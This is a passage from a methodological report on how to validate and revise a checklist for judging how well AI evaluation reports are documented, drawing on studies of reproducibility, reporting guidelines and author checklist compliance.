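Each source needs several expert raters because experts can disagree, and a checklist can't be expected to match their verdicts much better than they match each other's. Experts who helped draft the checklist should not take part. Experts' ratings are also only opinions. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from submissions to language-technology conferences. Reviewers rated reproducibility 8% higher when authors promised to release their code, the largest difference for any item, but these ratings don't show that anyone could reproduce the work. Submitting authors also filled in the checklists themselves, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath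 and Zhao, 2026) found that 44.9% of the explanations authors gave for "no" answers at a 2025 conference were poor.

### Groups known in advance

A team can also test the checklist on sources whose quality has already been judged and see whether it ranks them correctly. Jadad and colleagues did this with 36 trial reports, of which seven had previously been judged excellent, six had been judged poor, and 23 were randomly selected. Fourteen raters scored all 36.

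The first version of the scale had 11 items. Jadad and colleagues removed five that raters marked as met less than 15% or more than 85% of the time. From the remaining six, they then kept only the three that directly concerned bias: randomisation, blinding and patients who dropped out. All three versions put the groups in the expected order.

| Version | Maximum | Excellent | Random | Poor | Agreement between raters |
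|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 items | 13 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 0.59 |
| 6 items | 8 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| 3 items | 5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.66 |

Jadad and colleagues found the excellent and poor reports partly through the six judges who had chosen the scale's items, and all six then scored the reports. The scale may therefore have separated the two groups partly because the same people's idea of quality shaped both the scale and the groups. A checklist team could easily repeat this weakness.

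The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the analysis appears to count every rating separately, while the excellent and poor groups contain only 13 reports between them. The difference between the two groups is probably real. If all seven excellent reports averaged higher than all six poor ones, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 1,716. Single ratings were less reliable. With the three-item version, 99% of the ratings of poor reports were 2 or lower, but so were 29% of the ratings of excellent ones.

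Known groups tend to be extremes, which are easy to separate. Most users of a checklist want to distinguish between middling sources, and separating the best from the worst is little evidence that the checklist can do that.

The Jadad scale also mixes reporting with the quality of the trial. A trial without blinding loses up to two points, however clearly it is described, and one with an inappropriate method of randomisation loses a point. Jadad and colleagues intended this because they wanted to measure freedom from bias. Testing a reporting checklist requires groups of sources that differ only in reporting. Two versions of one document would work well, such as a benchmark paper before and after its authors added details that readers had asked for. Both versions describe the same benchmark, so only the reporting can explain a difference in scores.

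### Reproducing the result

If a source reports everything that matters, another team should be able to repeat the test and get a similar score. Raff applied this standard on a large scale, though to research methods rather than AI evaluations. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with code he wrote without looking at the paper's code. He recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether each was related to successful reproduction.

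Ten were. With 26 tests at the 5% level, one or two would probably pass by chance, but eight of the ten also pass a much stricter threshold that corrects for this. Some of the findings bear directly on the choice of fields:

- Papers that gave their hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training a model) were easier to reproduce.
- Papers that specified the computers used were not significantly easier to reproduce, and neither were papers whose authors had released their code.
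- Papers with detailed pseudo-code (an outline of the algorithm in near-program form) did well, but so did papers with none. Papers that only listed brief steps did worse, so a yes-or-no field for pseudo-code would have been misleading.
- Raff wrote to the authors of 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may have supplied missing facts, or authors who reply may also write more careful papers.

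The strongest relationship was with readability, but Raff measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he could write the program. A person who is failing to reproduce a paper will keep rereading it, so part of this relationship came from how he measured readability. Raff also tried to reproduce the papers alone, and someone with a different background might have succeeded with others.

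The finding about code depends on his decision not to use the original code. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers and used the original code where they could. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers that shared both code and data, compared with 33% of those that shared only data, though the first figure covers only seven papers. How useful a checklist field looks can therefore depend on what the reproducing team is allowed to use.

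Gundersen and colleagues also found that successful reproduction was related to the quality of data documentation but not of code documentation. The result for code is weaker than it sounds, because only papers that share code can have badly documented code, and those papers were the easiest to reproduce. A team should compare a conditional field with the yardstick only among sources to which the field applies.

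The closest recent test is *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026), in which 47 people were each asked to run one published method from computational social science. The success rate was 72% with the original documentation, 84% with documentation written to a checklist, and 90% with that documentation plus a ready-made computing environment.

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Only 18 people used the original documentation and 19 used the checklist version without the ready-made environment. A study would need about 185 people in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 72% to 84%. The groups also worked with different code repositories, so the documentation wasn't the only difference between them.

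Private questions, withdrawn models and high computing costs rule out many attempts to repeat AI evaluations, and outsiders have so far repeated very few published results. A team that makes an attempt must also decide in advance how close its score has to be to count as a match. In Miller's example of a 100-question test, two single runs with identical settings can differ by up to about 11 points through chance alone, so failing to match a score within 5 points would not show that the source left anything out. A match doesn't show that the source reported everything either, because a team can get the right score by guessing a missing setting correctly.

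### Readers' answers to questions

The most direct way to measure reporting quality is to give people a source and ask them questions about the evaluation. Momeni and colleagues asked something similar after each session. They found that 22% of people with the original documentation said they could compare their output with an expected result, compared with 63% of those with the checklist version. This gap is much wider than the one in success rates, which suggests that documentation can improve understanding even if it has little effect on whether the code runs. But only 20% of the group with the ready-made environment said they could make the comparison, because several of that group's methods lacked an expected result.

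The main danger is that the questions repeat the checklist. If a field requires the number of runs and the question is "How many runs were there?", the test is circular again. Someone who hasn't seen the checklist should write the questions, which should be about the conclusions a reader would draw.

| Question that repeats a field | Question about the reader's conclusion |
|---|---|
| How many runs did the team complete? | Would another run probably score within 2 points of this one? |
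| Did the model have internet access? | Could the model have looked up the answers? |
| Which version did the team test? | Does the score apply to the model now on sale? |

The answer key has to come from the testers or their logs, not from the document, and some testers won't cooperate. Readers also need a "can't tell" option, because a source that leads them to a confident wrong answer is worse than one that leaves them unsure.

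Some readers will already know the answers or guess. Giving a comparison group only the headline score can show how many questions people get right without the rest of the report. If the checklist is meant to help buyers, the readers in the test should be buyers.

### Agreement with another checklist

Comparing a new checklist with an established one takes little work, because the team only has to score the same sources twice. But it is the weakest of the five yardsticks. The two checklists may agree because one was copied from the other, along with its omissions. If they disagree, the team doesn't know which is wrong.

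Medical research has shown that established quality scales can disagree badly. In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues took 17 trials that compared two types of heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. They used each of 25 published quality scales to pick out the high-quality trials, then checked whether the newer type still looked better than the standard one.

| Number of scales | Result in high-quality trials | Result in low-quality trials |
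|---|---|---|
| 6 | No significant advantage for the newer drug | Significant advantage |
| 7 | Advantage | No advantage |
| 12 | Similar to the low-quality trials | Similar to the high-quality trials |

A reader who trusted only the high-quality trials could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the drug, depending on the scale used. A new scale that agreed closely with one of the six would have disagreed with some of the seven.

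Total quality scores had no significant relationship with the size of the drug's effect, but one component did. Trials in which the people assessing the outcome knew which drug a patient had received exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average (95% interval 1% to 57%). Jüni and colleagues concluded that researchers should examine the relevant aspects of quality individually. The scales measured the quality of trials as well as their reporting, but the advice also suits a reporting checklist. A total can hide a missing fact that would change a reader's conclusion, so the team should publish each field's score beside the total and test each field against the yardstick.

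### Altered documents

All five yardsticks compare different sources, which differ in many ways besides their reporting. A team can avoid this problem by changing a document and having it scored again. It deletes known details from a well-reported source and checks that the score falls, then adds uninformative text to a poorly reported source and checks that the score doesn't rise. The coders shouldn't know which documents have been altered, and no coder should score both versions of the same document.

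Suppose ten reports each earn 16 points out of 20, and the team deletes the facts behind four of those points from each report. The average score should fall from 80% to 60%. If coders notice only 34 of the 40 deletions, it will fall to 63%. The detection rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 93% if the deletions are independent. The team can look at the other six cases to see why coders gave credit for missing facts. For example, a deleted run count might still appear in a footnote, or a coder might have inferred it from the error bars.

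This version of the test shows only that coders can apply the checklist, because the team deletes the facts that the checklist requires. To test the choice of fields, the team should ask experts who haven't seen the checklist to delete the details they consider most important. If the score barely changes, the checklist is missing something that matters to experts.

Earlier experiments with altered papers suggest that readers without a checklist miss many errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which 607 journal reviewers received trial reports with nine major errors added and found 2.6 of them on average. A checklist may help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior reviewers using a tool based on CONSORT detected inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual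 review process did.

Language models have done poorly too. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o remove key details of the method from 508 accepted conference papers and then review both versions. The average soundness score did not change, and the overall rating fell by just 0.07 on a 10-point scale. The presentation score fell significantly, so the model seems to have counted the missing details as a flaw in the writing. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may do better.

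Li and colleagues also checked for changes that should not happen, as the empty-text test does. Finding no statistically significant rise in score isn't enough to pass, because a small study might miss a real one. The team should set a margin in advance, such as one field out of 20, and show that any rise is smaller.

The added text should sound relevant but contain no facts, for example "We selected sampling settings in line with established practice." *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a similar trial with 234 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model rewrote the authors' explanations of their checklist answers but left the papers unchanged. The model checking the answers then gave higher average scores on 14 of the 15 questions. Some rewrites included invented hardware details or a placeholder link to a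 code repository, and the checking model gave these full marks. Coders who must quote a specific fact for every point should be harder to fool, though they would still accept an invented fact.

### Document length

Longer documents have more room for facts, so they will usually score higher. The team should check whether the checklist outperforms a word count. Suppose the entries for A to H contain 900, 1,200, 800, 700, 400, 500, 300 and 200 words. The source the experts judged well reported then has the longer entry in 13 of the 16 pairs, or 0.81. The checklist's 0.875 is better by only one pair, which is too little for the team to claim that scoring the fields is more informative than counting words.

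One remedy is to compare sources of similar length. C, which the experts call poor, has 800 words, and the closest well-reported sources are A with 900 and D with 700. A scores higher than C on the checklist, but D and C tie, and two pairs are too few to support a conclusion. With a larger sample, the team could repeat the expert test within length bands or use a regression that includes both the score and the word count.

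Dividing the score by the number of pages would be a mistake. Raff divided his counts of tables and equations by page count, which makes sense because longer papers tend to have more of them. But a report needs to state the number of runs only once, however long the report is. A per-page score would rank a one-page report with five facts above a ten-page report with 20.

Length can also be part of good reporting. The papers that Raff had to read six or more times were on average 3 to 6 pages shorter than the more readable ones, and he suspects that page limits had forced out necessary details. If the team fully adjusts its scores for length, it may therefore remove some real differences in quality.

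The team can test whether checklist scores depend on content or just length by altering a short, poorly reported source. It makes two copies and adds 300 words of missing details to one and 300 words of filler to the other. With a good checklist, only the copy with the added details should score higher than the original.

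## Revising the checklist and guarding against empty compliance

A checklist field may fail to separate well-reported from poorly reported sources because its wording is vague, because it covers several facts at once, or because nobody reports the fact yet. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so statistics alone aren't enough to decide whether the field should stay.

### A decision for each field

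After testing, the team can work through four questions for every field:

1. Would the missing fact change any reader's conclusion? If not, drop the field, however well it separates sources.
2. Do coders agree on it? If not, reword it. If they disagree because sources often report only part of what it covers, split it.
3. Do sources differ on it? If nearly all pass or nearly all fail, move it to a required core, a list of facts that every source should state but that doesn't count towards a ranking.
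4. Do sources that experts judge well reported pass it more often than the others? If so, keep it in the ranking score. If not, reread the sources that don't fit, then reword it, split it or move it to the core.

When coders disagree about a field, it usually needs to be rewritten, not deleted. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), pairs of reviewers answered 108 questions about papers on animal research. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.90 on whether the title named the species and slightly below zero on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. Readers still need the unit of analysis, because ten mice in one cage may not count as ten independent results.

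The table applies the four questions to the invented sources A to H.

| Field | Test result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Equally common in well and poorly reported sources | Move to the core, because buyers need it |
| Elicitation | Separates sources by total score, but much less by experts' verdicts | Split into prompts, tools and limits, then retest |
| Scoring rule | Separates sources by both | Keep |
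| Run count | Separates sources by both | Keep |
| Incident definition | Nobody passes | Move to the core |
| Headline score | Everybody passes | Move to the core |

None of the six fields should be dropped. A field for the testing software's programming language might be worth dropping, since no plausible answer would change a reader's view of the score.

With elicitation still counted as one field, the ranking score now has three fields. A and B earn three points, C and D two, E and F one, and G and H none. The well-reported sources win 14 of their 16 comparisons with the poorly reported ones, as they did with six fields, so the three fields in the core didn't improve the separation. But B now ties with A even though B doesn't name the model version, so any missing core facts should appear beside the score. The team also used these eight sources to help choose the three fields, so it needs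 new sources to test the revised checklist.

### Fields that nobody or everybody satisfies

A field that every source fails may still change what authors write. *Enhancing reporting through structure* compares clinical trial protocols from before and after researchers received a template based on a reporting guideline. None of the 17 earlier protocols adequately covered harms, but 8 of the 17 later ones did. If the guideline's drafters had deleted the harms item because everyone failed it, the template would not have included it.

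Requiring authors to report a fact doesn't guarantee that they will. Hair and colleagues found that only 1 of 671 papers met the item on the animals' characteristics and health, although a journal had asked about half of the authors to complete a checklist that included it.

Fields that everybody satisfies take little effort to code, and they protect against backsliding. Companies sometimes stop publishing facts they once disclosed, as AI21 Labs did with its energy use. A team can also make a field stricter once everyone satisfies it, for example by requiring the model's exact version instead of just its name.

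### Writing to the checklist

Once authors know the fields, they can look for the easiest way to satisfy them. Most of the evidence on this comes from conferences where authors answer questions about their own papers. These forms are easier to abuse than a sheet that outsiders score, because a false "yes" has no consequences unless somebody checks it.

Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. They suspect that some of these authors did not answer truthfully. They also cite a check at NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%, leaving nearly three in ten claims unconfirmed.

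Boilerplate takes more effort than a false "yes" and is harder to spot. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, authors had to name the section of the paper that supported each "yes". Jinnath and Zhao found 132 checklists that cited each section more than four times on average. The worst had over 40 references to fewer than five sections. Some authors answered "yes" to a question about the risks of their work and cited a limitations section that discussed only technical details.

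Authors can also answer honestly but choose the easy fields. Suppose a report scores 8 out of 20. Its authors add six facts they already have, such as the provider's name and the sampling settings, and the score rises from 40% to 70%. Readers have learned something, but they may still not know who graded the answers or how many runs the team discarded. If every team does the same, the easy fields no longer separate well-reported sources from poorly reported ones.

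### Whether checklists change reporting

Hair and colleagues ran the largest trial of this question, using 1,689 manuscripts on animal research that PLOS ONE received in 2015. For a random half, the journal asked authors to complete a checklist based on the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting animal research and to give the page that covered each item. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

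None of the 672 papers that the journal accepted complied fully. Only 1 of 38 items improved significantly, which was the description of husbandry, such as food, temperature and lighting. It appeared in 52.1% of papers without the request and 74.1% with it. Laboratories know these facts and have little reason to hide them. By contrast, about 19% of papers in both groups stated whether the people measuring the results knew which treatment each animal had received.

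*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a much smaller trial of checking completed checklists, using 24 manuscripts about clinical trials. All the authors had submitted a completed CONSORT checklist, yet on average the manuscripts adequately reported fewer than five of eight core items. For half of the manuscripts, a specialist compared the checklist with the text and sent the authors specific requests, such as to state exactly who was blinded. This took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

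Other researchers have tried giving authors a template before they write. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) randomised 130 authors but received only 37 finished manuscripts (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*). The table shows the average share of items each group reported adequately. The items differ between studies, so only the gap within each row is meaningful.

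| Study | What authors received | Manuscripts scored | With it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues (medians) | Request for a completed checklist | 672 | 39.5% | 36.8% |
| Blanco and colleagues | Specific requests from a specialist | 24 | 88% | 71% |
| Struthers and colleagues | Writing template | 37 | 57% | 50% |
| *Enhancing reporting through structure* | Writing template | 34 | 82% | 64% |

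The specialist's requests look far more effective than the journal's request for a form, but the evidence is thin. The 95% interval for the adjusted improvement runs from 0.3 to 2.6 items out of eight, and the researchers had to estimate scores for six manuscripts that were rejected before revision. The evidence on templates is even weaker. The interval for the seven-point gap in the trial by Struthers and colleagues runs from −5 to +18 points, and the study of protocols had no random assignment.

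The early results from AI conferences are hard to interpret. Magnusson and colleagues compared "yes" answers from 2020 and 2021 with a hand check of 50 papers from 2018 and found increases on 8 of 10 items. But if three in ten "yes" answers were false, as with code at NeurIPS, an item with 57% "yes" answers would be present in only about 40% of papers. An apparent rise from 40% to 57% could therefore come entirely from false answers. Reporting rates also barely changed between the four conferences they studied.

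At NeurIPS 2024, authors could volunteer to have a language model comment on their checklist answers. According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, over 70% of those who answered a later survey found it useful. The study had no control group. The changes authors described mostly concerned their checklist answers. Fourteen planned to improve their explanations, while six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. When authors resubmitted a paper and rewrote an explanation, the new explanation was more than twice as long over half the time.

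In the organisers' test of gaming, the model raised the scores by rewriting explanations. It had three attempts and saw the assistant's feedback after each. Any author with a chatbot could do the same, so if an automated checker gives unlimited feedback, authors may learn how to satisfy the checker.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing checklist answers to make authors more accountable. EMNLP 2025 published them, but nearly half of the explanations for "no" answers were empty or had at most ten words. Without comparable figures from a year when answers were private, nobody can tell whether publication helped. No randomised trial appears to have tested whether a checklist changes how AI developers report evaluations.

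### Defences against empty compliance

Asking concrete questions is the easiest way to guard against empty compliance. Anyone can answer "yes" to "Did you report the runs adequately?", but answering "How many complete runs lie behind the score?" requires a number. The quotations on the scoring sheet also help, because a section reference shows only where the fact might be.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations, but this could encourage empty compliance. "We completed one run" answers the question fully in four words, and a language model can produce fifty words without answering it. Coders should judge whether the required fact is there and ignore the length.

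#### Fields that must agree

Facts that depend on one another are harder to invent or copy than isolated ones. A coder, or simple software, can check several of them:

- The numbers of correct answers, wrong answers, refusals and exclusions should add up to the number of items.
- A source that reports variation between runs should report more than one run.
- A test without internet access should not list web search among the tools.
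- The score should be possible given the number of attempts.

The last check can be applied to Anthropic's score of 67.4% on the 113 DeepSWE tasks. If each attempt either passes or fails, one run could score 67.3% or 68.1% but nothing in between. Five runs make 565 attempts, and 381 successes would give 67.4%, so the score is consistent with the five trials Anthropic reports.

Contradictions are common enough to make such checks worthwhile. Jinnath and Zhao found at least one in 15.5% of checklists for the main EMNLP track, although their abstract gives an overall figure of 6%. Typically, an author denies using any datasets or software but then claims to have documented them. Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling the follow-up questions after a "no". That would prevent the contradiction but also hide a sign of carelessness, so it seems better to flag the conflict and have the author correct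 it.

#### Random audits against logs

A quotation proves that a statement is in the source, and consistent figures make the statement more plausible, but somebody has to compare it with the logs to establish that it is true. The audit team should choose the sources and statements at random after publication, so that authors can't prepare only the ones that will be checked. If one in ten of a publisher's statements is false, an audit of 20 random statements has an 88% chance of finding at least one error, and an audit of five has a 41% chance. If the logs are sensitive, an independent party can do the comparison and publish an attestation. Any refusal to show the logs should also be made public.

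Logs help only if the authors have not edited them. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose that separate software observe each experiment and send a record to an outside service, which signs it. Any later change to the record would invalidate the signature. The service would also count failed and interrupted runs, which would make it harder to publish only the best run.

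Keita and Homan have built such a system, K-Veritas, and acknowledge that it can't detect runs performed outside it. When a model runs on a company's servers, the software could record the requests and replies but could not confirm which version of the model answered.

A team can use a simpler check on its own drafts. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an automated research system that stores every value from its experiments in a registry and rejects a draft if a number in the abstract or results doesn't match. The model that writes the draft can't change the registry. The check catches copying errors and invented figures, but outsiders still have to trust whoever controls the registry.

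### Ranking sources or showing gaps

Publishing scores gives developers a reason to improve their reporting, but also to game the checklist. Researchers disagree about how to balance these incentives.

Reuel and colleagues assign no letter grades, pass marks or rankings in Evaluation Cards. Readers see what is missing, either as a list of technical settings or in a plain sentence saying, for example, that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. This suits readers with different needs, since a missing token limit may matter to a researcher and not to a hospital. It also gives authors less reason to fill in easy fields just to raise a score. But they also calculate a completeness score from 0 to 1 for each benchmark, and anyone could sort the benchmarks by it.

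Wan and colleagues rank companies both to inform readers and to change the companies' behaviour, and they have some evidence that the ranking changes behaviour. Every company in both the 2023 and 2024 editions of their transparency index published new information for the 2024 edition, and companies set up internal procedures to prepare their reports. However, the team also started asking companies for reports that year, so the request may have had more effect than the ranking.

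The pressure may also fade once a company no longer ranks near the bottom. In 2025 the index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

Showing which fields an evaluation report omits is a better default than giving it a total score. A public table of developers that omit the run count puts pressure on each of them, and they can close the gap only by reporting it. A total score lets them make up for the omission by reporting something easier. A team that also wants to rank sources should use broad groups that its data can distinguish and print the missing core facts beside them.

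### Changing versions

A checklist has to change as tests change. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" and intend to update it. But any revision can change a source's score even if its reporting stays the same. If a source passes 16 of 20 fields and the team moves three fields that every source passes into the core, the source is left with 13 of 17, and its score falls from 80% to 76%.

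The team should therefore score the same old sources under both versions of the checklist before claiming a trend, and ideally score the new sources under both as well. The averages below are invented.

| Sources | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2026 | 62% | 50% |
| Published in 2027 | 61% | 55% |

From 2026 to 2027, the average score rose by five points under version 2 and barely changed under version 1. Authors seem to have started reporting the facts that version 2 added, without improving on the older fields. A team that compared the 2026 scores under version 1 with the 2027 scores under version 2 would instead report a seven-point fall.

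Even the five-point rise could be due to chance. With 20 different sources in each year and a standard deviation of 14 points between sources, the 95% interval for the rise is about plus or minus nine points. Following the same publishers from year to year would usually narrow that interval.

The same coders should score both years' sources in mixed order, since coders can become stricter or more lenient over time. The rules for what counts as a source must also stay the same. The transparency index kept all 100 of its indicators between 2023 and 2024, but much of the rise in its average came from letting companies submit information that had not been public before.
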